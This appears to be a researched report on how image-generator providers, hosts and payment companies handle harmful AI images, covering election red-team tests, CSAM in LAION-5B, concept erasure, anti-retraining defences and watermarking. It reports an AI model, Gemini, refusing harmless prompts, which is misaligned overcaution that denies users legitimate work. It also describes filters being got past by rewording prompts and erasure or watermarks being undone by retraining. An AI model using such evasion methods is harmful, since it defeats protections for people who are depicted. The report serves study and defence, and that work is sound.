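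Jones also complained about images that users did not want. In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, Jones (2024) describes entering only the words "car accident" into Copilot Designer, another Microsoft product running on DALL·E 3. One image showed a woman in underwear kneeling in front of the car, and others showed women in lingerie on the bonnet. Jones told O'Brien (2024), in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, that ChatGPT's own safeguards already dealt with many of these problems. If so, OpenAI and Microsoft were selling the same model with different amounts of protection.

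Microsoft had a commercial reason to get rid of such pictures, yet Jones says he spent three months urging it to withdraw the product, or at least to add a warning and change its Android age rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+", and that it did neither. This may be because an occasional image of this kind does the provider little harm, since the user just tries again, while a warning or a higher age rating would affect every customer.

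Microsoft responded faster to publicity. Jones sent his letters to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission on 6 March 2024. Two days later, The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) reported that Copilot now blocked the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty" (slang for cannabis), as well as requests for images of children with assault rifles. It still produced images of violent car crashes. A provider can quickly block a phrase that has appeared in the news, but the block also stops campaigners who want an ordinary poster.

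### Google pauses Gemini's pictures of people

Google's trouble that February began with an attempt to improve the pictures users got. Image generators tend to draw certain kinds of people by default. DALL·E 3 tended to draw people who looked white, female and young when the prompt did not specify. OpenAI responded by having ChatGPT add more varied descriptions to such prompts. In tests by Brookings, certain words in a prompt appeared to trigger the addition. A news article reproduced in the AI Incident Database dates OpenAI's first use of this method, which was hidden from users, to July 2022.

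OpenAI admitted that rewriting could change what the user meant. In one example, rewriting added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman to the potato citizens in a request for tiny potato kings ruling a kingdom of potatoes. OpenAI's best set-up passed each prompt through a second language model and scored 77.1 on an internal test, compared with 60.8 with no adjustment. Citing speed, performance and user experience, OpenAI launched with a simpler version that scored 64.0, achieving about a fifth of that improvement. A second model would have made everyone wait longer for their pictures, including the many users whose prompts needed no correction.

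Google's Gemini app began generating pictures of people in early February 2024, and Google paused the feature about three weeks later. O'Brien reports that users had received images such as people of colour in Nazi-era uniforms. Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke", according to Morris's *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (2024).

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation of what had gone wrong. First, Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. This tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Second, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan said that a user who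 asked for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that.

Raghavan did not say how the tuning worked. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* explains that Gemini reworked each request before passing it to Imagen 2, the model that drew the picture, and the article in the AI Incident Database suggests that it inserted terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary". Google had not confirmed these instructions, and part of the evidence was one person's claim to have got Gemini to describe them. Still, hidden additions would explain the false pictures. A rule that adds variety whenever the wording leaves ethnicity open would treat a request for a soldier in a Nazi-era uniform the same way as a request for someone walking a dog, because neither mentions ethnicity.

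Nobody had made these images to hurt a real person. The first people affected were users who received images they had not asked for or no image at all, and Google responded by switching off the whole category. Jones cited this to Microsoft's board as an example of prompt action. Both companies had a problem with unwanted images, but Google's was in the headlines, and Google had more at stake because looking careless about history could hurt a business built on answering questions. Raghavan stressed that Gemini was separate from Google Search and recommended Search for reliable information.

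### Election tests on five tools

Election images raise a different difficulty, because some of the most damaging ones show no particular person. In February 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested four generators with 40 prompts each, 160 runs in all. Half of the prompts described Joe Biden or Donald Trump in a compromising situation, such as in a jail cell, and the rest described apparent evidence of fraud or intimidation at the polls, such as ballots in a dumpster.

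Researchers tried each prompt as written, then attempted a reworded version up to five times, for example describing Trump instead of naming him. A run counted as a failure if either round produced an image that matched the prompt and that at least two of three researchers found realistic and misleading. The tools failed in 41% of runs.

| Tool | Candidates | Voting | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
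| Midjourney | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Microsoft Image Creator | 0% | 75% | 38% |
| DreamStudio (Stability AI) | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| ChatGPT Plus | 0% | 55% | 28% |

(The Center did not state DreamStudio's rate for candidates; it follows from the other two.)

The two tools built on OpenAI's model blocked every image of a candidate but still produced false evidence about voting more than half the time. A provider can put "Biden" on a list of blocked words, but no equivalent word identifies a misleading picture of a ballot box. One of the Center's prompts asked only for hundreds of people waiting in line to vote, which a newspaper might want as an illustration. The Center wrote in one place that the tools had failed to enforce their policies and in another that the voting images did not appear to violate them.

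The overall rates are an imperfect ranking of safeguards. DreamStudio rarely refused a prompt and did fairly well only because many of its images contained obvious errors. ChatGPT Plus produced no realistic images in the first round, so all its failures came from reworded prompts.

In August 2024 X gave paying subscribers an image generator inside its chatbot Grok, using a model from Black Forest Labs. Musk, who owns X, promoted it as part of an eight-dollar monthly subscription (NPR, 2024). Some of his fans saw it as an answer to Gemini (Fortune, 2024). Grok refused none of the 60 election prompts the Center tried, according to The Independent's *X's AI tool Grok lacks effective guardrails preventing election disinformation*. It drew convincing pictures of Trump but had trouble with Kamala Harris, Tim Walz and JD Vance.

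Grok did have filters. When the Center asked for hateful images, Grok accepted only 6 of 20 prompts as first worded, but all 20 after the researchers changed some words. Its failure to refuse any political prompts therefore looks more like a decision than a technical limit. Having few restrictions helped sell subscriptions, and X also hosted the images that subscribers posted, including a fake image of Harris that got a million views.

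### An audit over 18 weeks

*Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Greene, Norton and Shapiro, 2025) repeated its test every week from 4 August to 30 November 2024. A single test would have shown a provider's rules on only one day. The prompts came from news headlines, because people trying to make political pictures would probably draw on the news.

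The researchers collected headlines from 31 news sites of high and low quality and selected 25 for each of eight politicians (Trump, Vance, Harris, Biden, and four men then being considered as Harris's running mate, Walz, Josh Shapiro, Mark Kelly and Andy Beshear). Where a politician had too few headlines, they put his name into headlines about Harris. They used GPT-4o to turn each of the 200 headlines into a request for a photograph and to write a second version with slightly different wording. Every week they sent all 400 prompts to OpenAI, Stability AI and StarryAI, a smaller service aimed at artists, through the companies' interfaces for software developers.

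| | OpenAI | Stability AI | StarryAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | DALL·E 3 | Stable Image Core | RealVisXL, based on Stable Diffusion XL |
| Blocked, of 7,200 requests | 1,227 (17%) | 1,063 (15%) | 0 |
| Rewrote names out of prompts | Yes | No | No |
| Blocked the second wording too, when it blocked the first | 25% | 96% | – |

OpenAI's main protection was rewriting prompts, which customers could not switch off. A request for Walz campaigning across the country became one for "a Caucasian male politician" doing the same. Every original prompt named a politician, but only 1% of the rewritten ones contained a politician's name, and most of those used "Vance" as an invented man's first name. The rewritten prompts otherwise stayed close to the originals, with average similarity scores of at least 0.92 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning.

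OpenAI's blocking was much less consistent. Of the prompts it blocked at least once, it blocked 82% in fewer than half of the weeks. It blocked only one prompt in all 18 weeks, which was based on a headline from the conservative site Newsmax accusing Harris of staging a coup against Biden. A small change of wording usually got past a block. The inconsistency probably did the politicians little harm, because the rewriting would have removed their names anyway, but it means many customers didn't get a picture for no consistent reason.

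Stability AI blocked almost nothing until late October. Then, two weeks before the election and with no clear change in its published policy, its blocking rate jumped to about 64%, roughly 85 times the previous week's rate. It refused 96% of the prompts about people on either party's presidential ticket (Trump and Vance, Harris and Walz), an average too high for it to have favoured one party by much. It refused 31.5% of the prompts about the other four politicians. The blocking stopped two weeks after the election, and those four weeks account for nearly all of Stability AI's 1,063 refusals.

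The timing suggests that Stability AI was trying to protect itself from scandal. A fake photograph of Harris could harm her in September or December too, but the company whose tool made it would get far more attention in the week of the election. This is a guess, because Greene and colleagues do not report a reason from Stability AI.

When either OpenAI or Stability AI blocked a prompt, the other blocked it in the same week only about 10% of the time. This was partly because OpenAI had removed the names before its image model received the prompt.

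In their audit, Greene and colleagues counted refusals but did not judge whether the resulting pictures could deceive anyone. Many of the prompts described ordinary speeches and dinners, so a high refusal rate does not necessarily mean good protection. The researchers also left out models that people run on their own computers. Microsoft, which had a close partnership with OpenAI, supported the project.

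No one could have predicted from a published policy what these services would do. Greene and colleagues cite OpenAI's count of more than 250,000 requests it rejected for images of the candidates in the month before the election. OpenAI and others have since relaxed many such rules, and tests in 2026 found different behaviour.

### What users can find out

A user whose prompt is refused at least learns that a rule exists, though often not which one. In August 2024, NewsGuard, which rates news sites, asked for a photograph of Trump addressing Black supporters. DALL·E 3 responded that it could not depict a real person, and Midjourney returned "Prompt flagged by AI moderator." IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* quotes Microsoft's message that a prompt "may conflict with our content policy". The message also invited users to report mistakes and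 warned that further violations could lead to suspension. Someone blocked for typing "pro choice" would have risked suspension by trying other words to find out what was wrong.

Rewriting is harder to detect than refusal, because a user who asks for one thing and gets another may well conclude that the model draws badly. Software developers who used DALL·E 3 received the revised prompt along with the picture and could compare it with their own. Much of what ChatGPT's users knew about the process came from a leak of OpenAI's instructions to the chat model. The Decoder learned from the leak, for example, that ChatGPT first translated every request into English.

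That also makes user reports less useful to the provider. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT* describes a button for reporting pictures that do not match the request. A user can press it when a politician's face comes out wrong, but cannot tell OpenAI whether a weak model or a deliberate rule caused it.

Providers have some good reasons to keep details private. The best is to make filters harder to evade, which was also one of the reasons for hiding the concepts in Stable Diffusion's safety checker. The Center's researchers got past Grok's filter by replacing "Holocaust" with related words, and the full blocklist would have shown them at once which words to avoid. A company may also have less admirable reasons. Customers can hold it to a published rule, but it can add a secret rule and drop it a month later without an announcement. GZERO Media's *What the Grok is going on?* noted that Grok reportedly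 banned nudity but that its exact policies had not been published, so outsiders had no detailed standard for judging its later conduct.

Providers withhold much more than the risk of evasion justifies. That risk is a good reason to keep the list of blocked words and the exact cut-offs secret, but not to hide that a service has removed a name from a prompt or added an ethnicity, because anyone trying to get round the rule can see the change in the finished picture. With a one-line notice, a Gemini user would have known why the soldiers looked wrong, and a Stability AI customer would have known why last week's prompt no longer worked.

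## Open-weight models, hosting sites and payment companies, 2023 to 2026

The provider of an open-weight model has to act against harmful images before release, through the training data and the weights. After release, the companies that store altered models, sell pictures made with them or process the payments have more control than the provider does.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched for child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, parts of which had been used to train Stable Diffusion. LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion links to pictures on the web, with captions. It doesn't contain the pictures, so anyone who wants to train a model on it has to download them.

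American law forbids most researchers to look at child abuse images, so Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, worked mainly with digital fingerprints. Thiel took links that LAION's own classifier had marked as unsafe and ran them through PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that reduces a picture to a short code and compares it with the codes of known abuse images. Classifiers and a search for similar pictures found more candidates. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully view the material, confirmed matches where it could. The researchers viewed none of it, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023) reports 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside experts validated 1,008.

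LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and published a cleaned version in August 2024. LAION says it compared its links with about 16 million codes from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008 (LAION, 2024). It calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead by then. Thiel had called the Stanford figure a significant undercount because the lists of known images are incomplete and many pictures had already disappeared from the web. Both claims can be true, because LAION's bound covers only images that the child-protection organisations already knew about.

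Even so, the 1,008 links were only about one in 5.8 million of those in the dataset. Thiel did not think they drastically changed what a model could draw, since a model that has learned about children and sexual activity can combine the two. But he considered some influence likely, and warned that several copies of the same picture could reinforce the likeness of a particular victim. The dataset itself also harmed those victims, regardless of its effect on the models.

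LAION had filtered its links before the first release, but one of its lead engineers wrote in 2021 that there was "no guarantee" the filters had caught everything. Thiel pointed out that LAION could have checked the links against lists of known images at that stage. American law gave companies little reason to do this, because online services must report apparent CSAM when they learn of it but have no duty to look for it. Marcus Rogers, a forensics researcher at Purdue University, told 404 Media that companies "just don't want to know". Searching costs money, and finding CSAM creates legal obligations and bad publicity.

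Afterwards each organisation could say that others were responsible. LAION stressed that it distributed only links. Hugging Face, which hosts other people's datasets and models and had offered LAION-5B for download, said that users were responsible for what they uploaded. Stability AI said that another company, Runway, had released Stable Diffusion 1.5, and that its own models had used a filtered part of the dataset. Fortune (2023) reported that Thiel wanted legitimate platforms, such as the model-sharing site Civitai, to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion. Eight months later, in August 2024, Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face. By then people had been copying and modifying it for almost two years.

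Even after known abuse images are removed from its training data, a model can combine what it learns from pictures of children with what it learns from adult sexual content. Stability AI's founder gave this as the reason for filtering out nudity in 2022. Child-safety organisations have instead recommended removing children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that pledged to follow their advice. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested that idea in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, using a harmless stand-in for the forbidden content. The best automatic detector found 94% of the children, which would leave millions of them in a collection of billions. They concluded that such filtering gives limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight ones. It also affected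 ordinary pictures. For instance, the filtered models had trouble with playgrounds and changed how they depicted mothers. An open-weight provider that filters out children therefore makes its model less useful to parents and illustrators without stopping people who want to create abuse images.

### How concept erasure works

Training a large model again is expensive, so researchers looked for ways to remove a concept from a finished one. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, proposed a method called Erased Stable Diffusion, which needs only the name of the concept and no new training pictures. It starts with two copies of the model. One stays frozen, and training changes the other until its noise estimates follow this rule:

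$$\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t,c,t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)\big]$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $x_t$ is a half-finished picture at step $t$ of the denoising.
- $c$ is the concept to erase, such as the word "nudity".
- $\theta^*$ stands for the frozen original weights and $\theta$ for the weights that training changes.
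- $\epsilon$ is a model's estimate of the noise in the picture. An estimate with $c$ in the brackets uses the concept as its prompt, and one without $c$ uses no prompt.
- $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure.

The right-hand side has the same form as the blend $a + \lambda(b-a)$ that makes a picture follow its prompt, but its multiplier is negative, so training moves the edited model's estimates away from whatever the word "nudity" would add. For example, if the frozen model estimates 0.2 for one number in the grid without the word and 0.5 with it, the training target at $\eta = 1$ is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. After 1,000 such training steps, the edited model steers away from nudity when someone asks for it.

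Gandikota and colleagues chose which weights to change according to what they wanted to erase. Changing only the cross-attention layers, which connect the picture to the words, works well for an artist's style, because users normally ask for a style by name. Nudity often appears when nobody has mentioned it, so to erase it they changed the other layers, which affect the picture whatever the prompt contains. The method is therefore useful against unwanted images as well as harmful ones.

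The researchers tested the edited model on 4,703 prompts known to produce inappropriate images. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and the edited model produced 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Stability AI had trained on filtered data at far greater expense, produced 417.

Editing the model also makes it worse at drawing other content. Gandikota and colleagues had three versions of the edited model draw ordinary objects, such as churches and golf balls, and measured how much less often an image classifier recognised them.

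| Strength $\eta$ | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

The strongest setting leaves about half as much nudity as the weakest but damages everything else nearly five times as much. A provider that cares about its ordinary users will be tempted to stop at a setting of 1.

Erasing a concept does the most damage to closely related content. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) measured how erasing "cat" with this method affected other images. A classifier's accuracy on pictures of panthers fell from 0.84 to 0.42, while pictures of houses and hot-air balloons were as good as before. Another method, Receler, removed cats more thoroughly but also removed most of the tigers. If the same pattern holds for nudity, erasing it will do more damage to pictures of swimwear and dance, medical illustrations and figure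 drawings than to landscapes.

### Defences against retraining

Aladawi, Alam and Karray found in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) that later training can bring erased content back, even when the new training pictures are unrelated to it. This contradicts Gandikota and colleagues' belief that nobody could get round the erasure, even with access to the weights.

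In *Patronus*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) built a defence for this situation. They first retrained the decoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, the part that expands the finished grid into a picture, to return a blank when the grid holds sexual content. Users can easily delete a separate filter, as they found with Stable Diffusion's original safety checker, but the software cannot make a picture without its decoder.

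The second part simulates the attack during training. The software makes a temporary copy of the model, trains it on explicit pictures, and tests whether it has learned to draw them. It then adjusts the real model so that the next copy will learn less. After many rounds, the model is harder to train to draw explicit pictures. The software also keeps training the model on harmless pictures so that it can still draw them.

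Li and colleagues attacked the protected model with three collections of hostile prompts, and between 1% and 3% of the prompts succeeded, compared with between 40% and 85% on the unprotected model. Harmless pictures stayed about as good as before, and the defence wrongly interfered with about 1% of harmless requests. The defence withstood retraining with up to roughly 2,000 pictures and 500 rounds, then began to fail. Li and colleagues say this is ten times the data and 25 times the computing needed to defeat earlier defences. They accept that no defence can stop someone willing to retrain the model from scratch.

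The extra cost would probably deter a curious teenager. It matters much less to a business, which has to defeat the defence only once and can then sell pictures to any number of customers. The defence does not affect the undefended copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that people already have. The provider has to pay for the defence, although most of the benefit would go to people who have never heard of the company.

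### Five open models in October 2026

*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* suggests that such defences have not become common in popular models. The researchers tested three models in the form their makers released: FLUX.1-dev from Black Forest Labs, and Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large from Stability AI. They also tested two variants that hobbyists had trained further and advertised as able to produce sexual content: AbsoluteReality, based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model Runway had withdrawn, and Juggernaut-XL, based on Stable Diffusion XL.

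The researchers switched off external safety filters, as any home user can. Eight people then rated 1,500 of the pictures, and each picture received at least four ratings. The table gives the share of pictures that showed the harmful content requested in the prompt. Each share is based on about 50 pictures.

| Model | Sexual | Gore | Stereotypes | Self-harm | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
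| FLUX.1-dev | 66% | 94% | 36% | 60% | 62% |
| AbsoluteReality | 54% | 84% | 46% | 4% | 32% |
| Juggernaut-XL | 50% | 96% | 40% | 28% | 36% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 36% | 98% | 66% | 58% | 70% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 32% | 74% | 34% | 22% | 28% |

For comparison, about 1% of the pictures made from ordinary news captions had any sexual content. So nudity is common in these models' pictures when users request it but fairly rare when they don't.

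The effect of the hobbyists' extra training is harder to judge. Juggernaut-XL produced sexual pictures more often than the model it came from, 50% against 32%, but with 50 pictures from each, the difference is only nine pictures and could be chance. FLUX.1-dev, which had no extra training from hobbyists, produced them more often than either variant. The researchers nevertheless describe the variants as particularly prone to sexual content, based on an automatic count over a much larger set of pictures. In that count, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 46% of AbsoluteReality's pictures and 33% of Juggernaut-XL's as sexual, compared with 10% or 11% for each of the others. The human raters counted even mild cases, and the tool misses most of what they counted, so the two rankings may reflect different degrees of explicitness.

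The danger to a depicted person also depends on whether viewers would mistake the picture for a photograph. The raters judged 30.9% of FLUX.1-dev's harmful pictures clearly realistic, compared with 1.7% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

The same ratings were used to test three tools that could check uploads to a hosting site. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of harmful pictures that the tool caught, and the second is the share of the pictures it flagged that were harmful.

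| Content | OpenAI | Amazon Rekognition | Google's ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 30.4% / 98.2% | 70.7% / 64.7% | 20.1% / 10.0% |
| Gore and violence | 68.6% / 93.4% | 63.4% / 93.7% | 37.2% / 59.3% |
| Self-harm | 14.9% / 93.3% | 64.9% / 17.5% | 58.5% / 9.4% |
| Hate speech | 4.3% / 3.5% | 6.8% / 100% | 56.0% / 22.4% |
| Stereotypes | 8.2% / 5.2% | 0% / 0% | 31.7% / 9.9% |

The last two rows are a little unfair because OpenAI's tool and ShieldGemma have no category for hate speech or stereotypes, and the researchers used the highest score each tool gave in any category.

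OpenAI's tool has a low catch rate for sexual pictures partly because of where the researchers set the cut-off. Given a random sexual picture and a random harmless one, the tool scores the sexual one higher about 92% of the time. A site could therefore catch many more sexual pictures by lowering the cut-off, but it would also wrongly block more harmless ones.

A nudity detector can identify a picture of a naked woman, but even a better one would not show whether she is real or whether she agreed to the picture, which is the main question.

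### From the model maker to the payment company

A model maker such as Black Forest Labs gains customers and reputation from a widely used open model. If a stranger uses the model to make a fake nude image of a classmate, the company earns nothing from the image and usually loses nothing. It has some reason to avoid a scandal at release, but very little reason to spend money making the model harder to retrain for such images, because its users will never notice that protection.

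The people who make variants are often hobbyists who want recognition, tips or commissions. Some of their variants produce sexual content in general, and others reproduce one person's face. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted nearly 35,000 downloadable variants made to depict identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96% of the variants depicted women. The download count doesn't show how many pictures people made, and some of the pictures were surely innocent, but many of the variants' descriptions made a sexual purpose clear.

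Most of those variants were on Civitai, which sells memberships and a site currency that users spend on generating pictures. Its rules prohibited sexual images of real people but allowed variants that imitated real people and variants for pornography. Both kinds brought visitors to the site, and a user could download one of each and combine them to make the prohibited images on their own computer.

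Civitai's suppliers had similar reasons to tolerate this. According to internal messages that 404 Media obtained in 2023, staff at OctoML, whose technology powered the site's image generation, thought some of the pictures could count as "child pornography" but decided at that point to keep Civitai as a customer.

Payment companies had more effect. In April 2025 Civitai tightened its rules on extreme sexual content, and in May it announced that its card processor was dropping it. Civitai blamed the processor's discomfort with sexual AI content, even when that content was lawful and moderated. In the same week it banned all models and images depicting real people, sexual or not, which years of press criticism had not led it to do. Civitai said other payment companies required the ban before they would continue talks.

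Many of the banned variants soon reappeared elsewhere. In July 2025, 404 Media found that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Unlike Civitai's, most of Hugging Face's business has nothing to do with pictures of people. Companies pay it to host and run models of every kind, so a scandal over deepfakes could cost it far more than the variants bring in. It also holds so many models that it relies heavily on automatic scans and user reports, and reports can take time to handle. Nobody dealt with a 2022 complaint about an entry in LAION-5B, whose caption appeared to describe child abuse, for seven months. In July 2026, *Hugging Face Reportedly Plagued With AI Models Generating Adult Deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reported that researchers had again found models on Hugging Face that would generate non-consensual deepfakes.

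A nudification tool turns a photograph of a clothed person into a nude or sexualised image. Its operator sells these harmful images, so refusing a request means losing a sale. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, examined 85 such websites in July 2025. Together they had about 18.5 million visitors a month, and Indicator estimated that they might earn up to 36 million dollars a year. The operators publish no accounts to check this against, and the estimate excludes apps and chat services. It works out to at most 16 cents per visit. With so little revenue from each one, the business depends on cheap computing and on free models that others paid to develop.

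These sites also need ordinary services. Indicator found that most of them used Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or for delivering their pages, and that more than half let users sign in with a Google account. Losing one such service can shut a site down. MrDeepFakes, the largest website for sexual deepfake videos, stayed online through years of publicity and complaints from the women in its videos, but shut down in May 2025. Its operators said that a critical service provider, which they did not name, had permanently withdrawn, and also mentioned a loss of data.

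### Why a payment company gives up sooner

A payment company earns only a small part of each sale but shares the damage from a scandal, so it has reason to drop a risky customer well before the customer has reason to change. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hosting site takes 1 million dollars a year by card and the processor keeps 3%, or 30,000 dollars. If a scandal would cost the processor 600,000 dollars in penalties and lost business, the processor does better to drop the site once the chance of a scandal passes 5% a year. The site keeps 970,000 dollars before its other costs. If a scandal also cost the site 600,000 dollars, it could have one every year and still keep 370,000 dollars before those other costs.

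That makes payment companies powerful but crude enforcers. The processor in the example would have to spend part of its 30,000 dollars examining the site's pictures, and it would still not know which of the people in them had agreed to be shown. Refusing all sexual AI content costs much less.

### The case for open models

Open models have uses that would be lost if companies refused all of them. Thiel could find the abuse images in LAION-5B because anyone could inspect the dataset. Outsiders have no comparable way to check the data behind DALL·E or Midjourney. LAION argues that research on image models is reproducible only when the data is public. Its own history supports this, since the inspection led to a cleaner dataset. This doesn't mean everyone needs access, and LAION now releases the cleaned dataset only to people who state their affiliation and agree to use it for research.

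In many countries, adults may legally make and view sexual images of invented people. These images harm no depicted person, as long as the face does not match a real person's. Most large hosted services refused to generate them in 2023 and 2024, so an artist who worked with nudes could either use an open model or go without.

People who run downloaded models also benefit from not depending on one company's rules. In October 2024, Stability AI's hosted service began to refuse most requests for pictures of politicians, but the change did not affect people running a downloaded Stability AI model. A downloaded model keeps working the same way after the company changes its rules, both for a newspaper cartoonist and for a man making nude pictures of a colleague.

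But none of these arguments requires a public library of models that imitate named women. Researchers can study image generation without one, and artists who invent the people in their pictures don't need one either. Civitai's ban also removed lawful uses of a likeness, such as political satire and variants that people train on their own faces. People can still make such variants privately, so the ban takes less away from lawful users but also gives less protection to people who don't want to be imitated.

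### Do payment companies separate lawful from harmful content?

The record from 2025 suggests that payment companies reduce harm only when their demands concern the people depicted. Civitai's ban on depicting real people was fairly well targeted, because it covered pictures that could have a victim and still allowed invented characters. The loss of card payments was poorly targeted, because by Civitai's account the processor objected to explicit AI content in general, much of which harms nobody. The processor has not publicly given its own account, so it may have had more harmful examples in mind.

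The game shop Itch.io is a clearer case of over-blocking. In July 2025 it removed all its adult games from its search pages, after campaigners had pressed payment companies about games that depicted rape and incest. Many of the hidden games depicted neither, and their characters were drawings. Itch.io said it had to act quickly to keep its ability to take payments.

Pressure from payment companies works best on businesses that want to remain respectable. Civitai and Itch.io have reputations, staff and lawful customers to protect. The operator of a nudification site can take cryptocurrency, or open a new account disguised as an ordinary shop, and lose only some of its sales. The 85 sites in Indicator's study were still in business two months after Civitai lost its card processor. Payment companies can still reduce such sites' revenue, and probably their size, because every extra step at the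 checkout drives away some customers. Meanwhile, governments have begun to ban the tools themselves.

Mastercard already had a more precise rule for conventional pornography. Since October 2021 it has required banks that serve adult websites to make sure each site checks the age and identity of everyone depicted and keeps a record of their consent. Applied to AI images, that rule would allow nudes of invented people but not of a real colleague who had not consented, which is close to what a depicted person would want. It would also be expensive to follow, because a site would have to establish that a face in an AI image belongs to no real person, or find the person and ask for consent. A payment processor that earns 3% of the sale has little reason to insist on that when it can refuse to serve the site.

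## Watermarks and labels, 2023 to 2026

A payment company that finds a nude picture on a customer's site may be unable to tell whether it is a photograph or AI-generated. Providers can help by marking their output with a visible logo, a signed record attached to the file, or a signal hidden in the pixels. These marks don't stop anyone from making a harmful image, so their value depends on what viewers, platforms and courts do with the information.

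### Visible marks and signed records

A visible mark is a logo that the provider's software draws over part of the finished picture, such as the small sparkle on images from Google's Gemini. Viewers can see it without special software, but it spoils part of the picture for honest users, and dishonest users have a strong reason to remove it. In autumn 2025, OpenAI promised a logo on every video from its Sora app, and within a week people were posting removal tutorials on YouTube, Reddit and TikTok, according to Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025).

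Provenance metadata leaves the picture as it is. Most large providers that use it follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. For an AI image, the process works like this:

1. The generator's software writes a list of statements about the picture, such as which tool made it. C2PA calls these statements assertions.
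2. The software calculates a hash of the picture, a short code that comes out differently if anyone alters the content, and adds it to the list.
3. It wraps the list in a "claim" and signs the claim with a secret key. A certificate links the key to the company. C2PA (2025) chose an existing type of certificate, X.509, which websites also use to prove their identity.
4. It attaches the signed bundle, known as a manifest or Content Credential, to the image file.
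5. Another person's software can later recalculate the hash and check the signature. If both are valid, the statements come from that company and nobody has changed the picture since.

Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains that the signature belongs to the vendor whose software or hardware created the record, not to the user. OpenAI, for example, signs the record for a picture made in ChatGPT. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, whether to trust a record depends on who signed it. A woman who finds a fake of herself with its record intact can therefore learn which company's tool made it, but usually not who typed the prompt.

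If a social platform strips the record during an upload, the picture looks the same but loses the name of the tool, the history of edits and the signature. The file is then indistinguishable from one that never had a record. Records are often lost by accident, and OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, resizing and changes of file format among the ordinary causes.

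### Stable Signature

An invisible watermark travels in the pixels, so it can survive the loss of the metadata. Stable Diffusion came with one in 2022, but the software added it in a separate step after generation, which anyone running the code could leave out. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, built the mark into the model itself:

1. They trained two networks together. One hid a message of 48 bits (zeros and ones) in a picture, and the other, the extractor, read the message back after the picture had been cropped, compressed or otherwise edited.
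2. They discarded the network that hid messages and kept the extractor.
3. They chose a fixed 48-bit signature and retrained the image model's decoder, which produces the full-size picture, until the extractor read that signature in every picture.
4. To check a picture, they ran the extractor and counted how many of the 48 bits matched the signature.

The retraining in the third step minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_m + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_i$$

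Here $\mathcal{L}_m$ is large when the extractor reads the wrong bits, and $\mathcal{L}_i$ is large when the picture differs visibly from the one the original decoder would have produced. The researchers set $\lambda$, the weight on the second error, to 2. Retraining used fewer than 500 pictures and took about a minute on one graphics processor.

Such a model has no separate watermarking step that users who download it could skip, so the watermark is harder to avoid. They can still change the weights, as hobbyists do with other open models, and this could remove the watermark.

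### How many bits have to match

Editing can damage some of the bits, so a detector has to accept an imperfect match. The extractor also returns 48 bits for a picture that has no watermark, and each of those bits has an even chance of matching. The probability that at least $\tau$ of them match by luck is

$$P(M \ge \tau) = \frac{1}{2^{48}} \sum_{k=\tau}^{48} \binom{48}{k}$$

where $M$ is the number of matching bits and $\binom{48}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose which $k$ bits match. There are about 281 trillion possible 48-bit messages, and about 88 million of them agree with a given signature in 41 or more places. Dividing one by the other gives 3.1 in 10 million. A platform that checked a billion unmarked pictures would wrongly flag about 310.

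A looser threshold detects more damaged marks but also produces more false alarms. The last column of this table uses an invented example in which each bit of the mark has a 90% chance of being read correctly after editing.

| Bits that must match | False alarms per billion unmarked pictures | Marked pictures caught |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | about 31,000 | 99% |
| 41 | about 310 | 90% |
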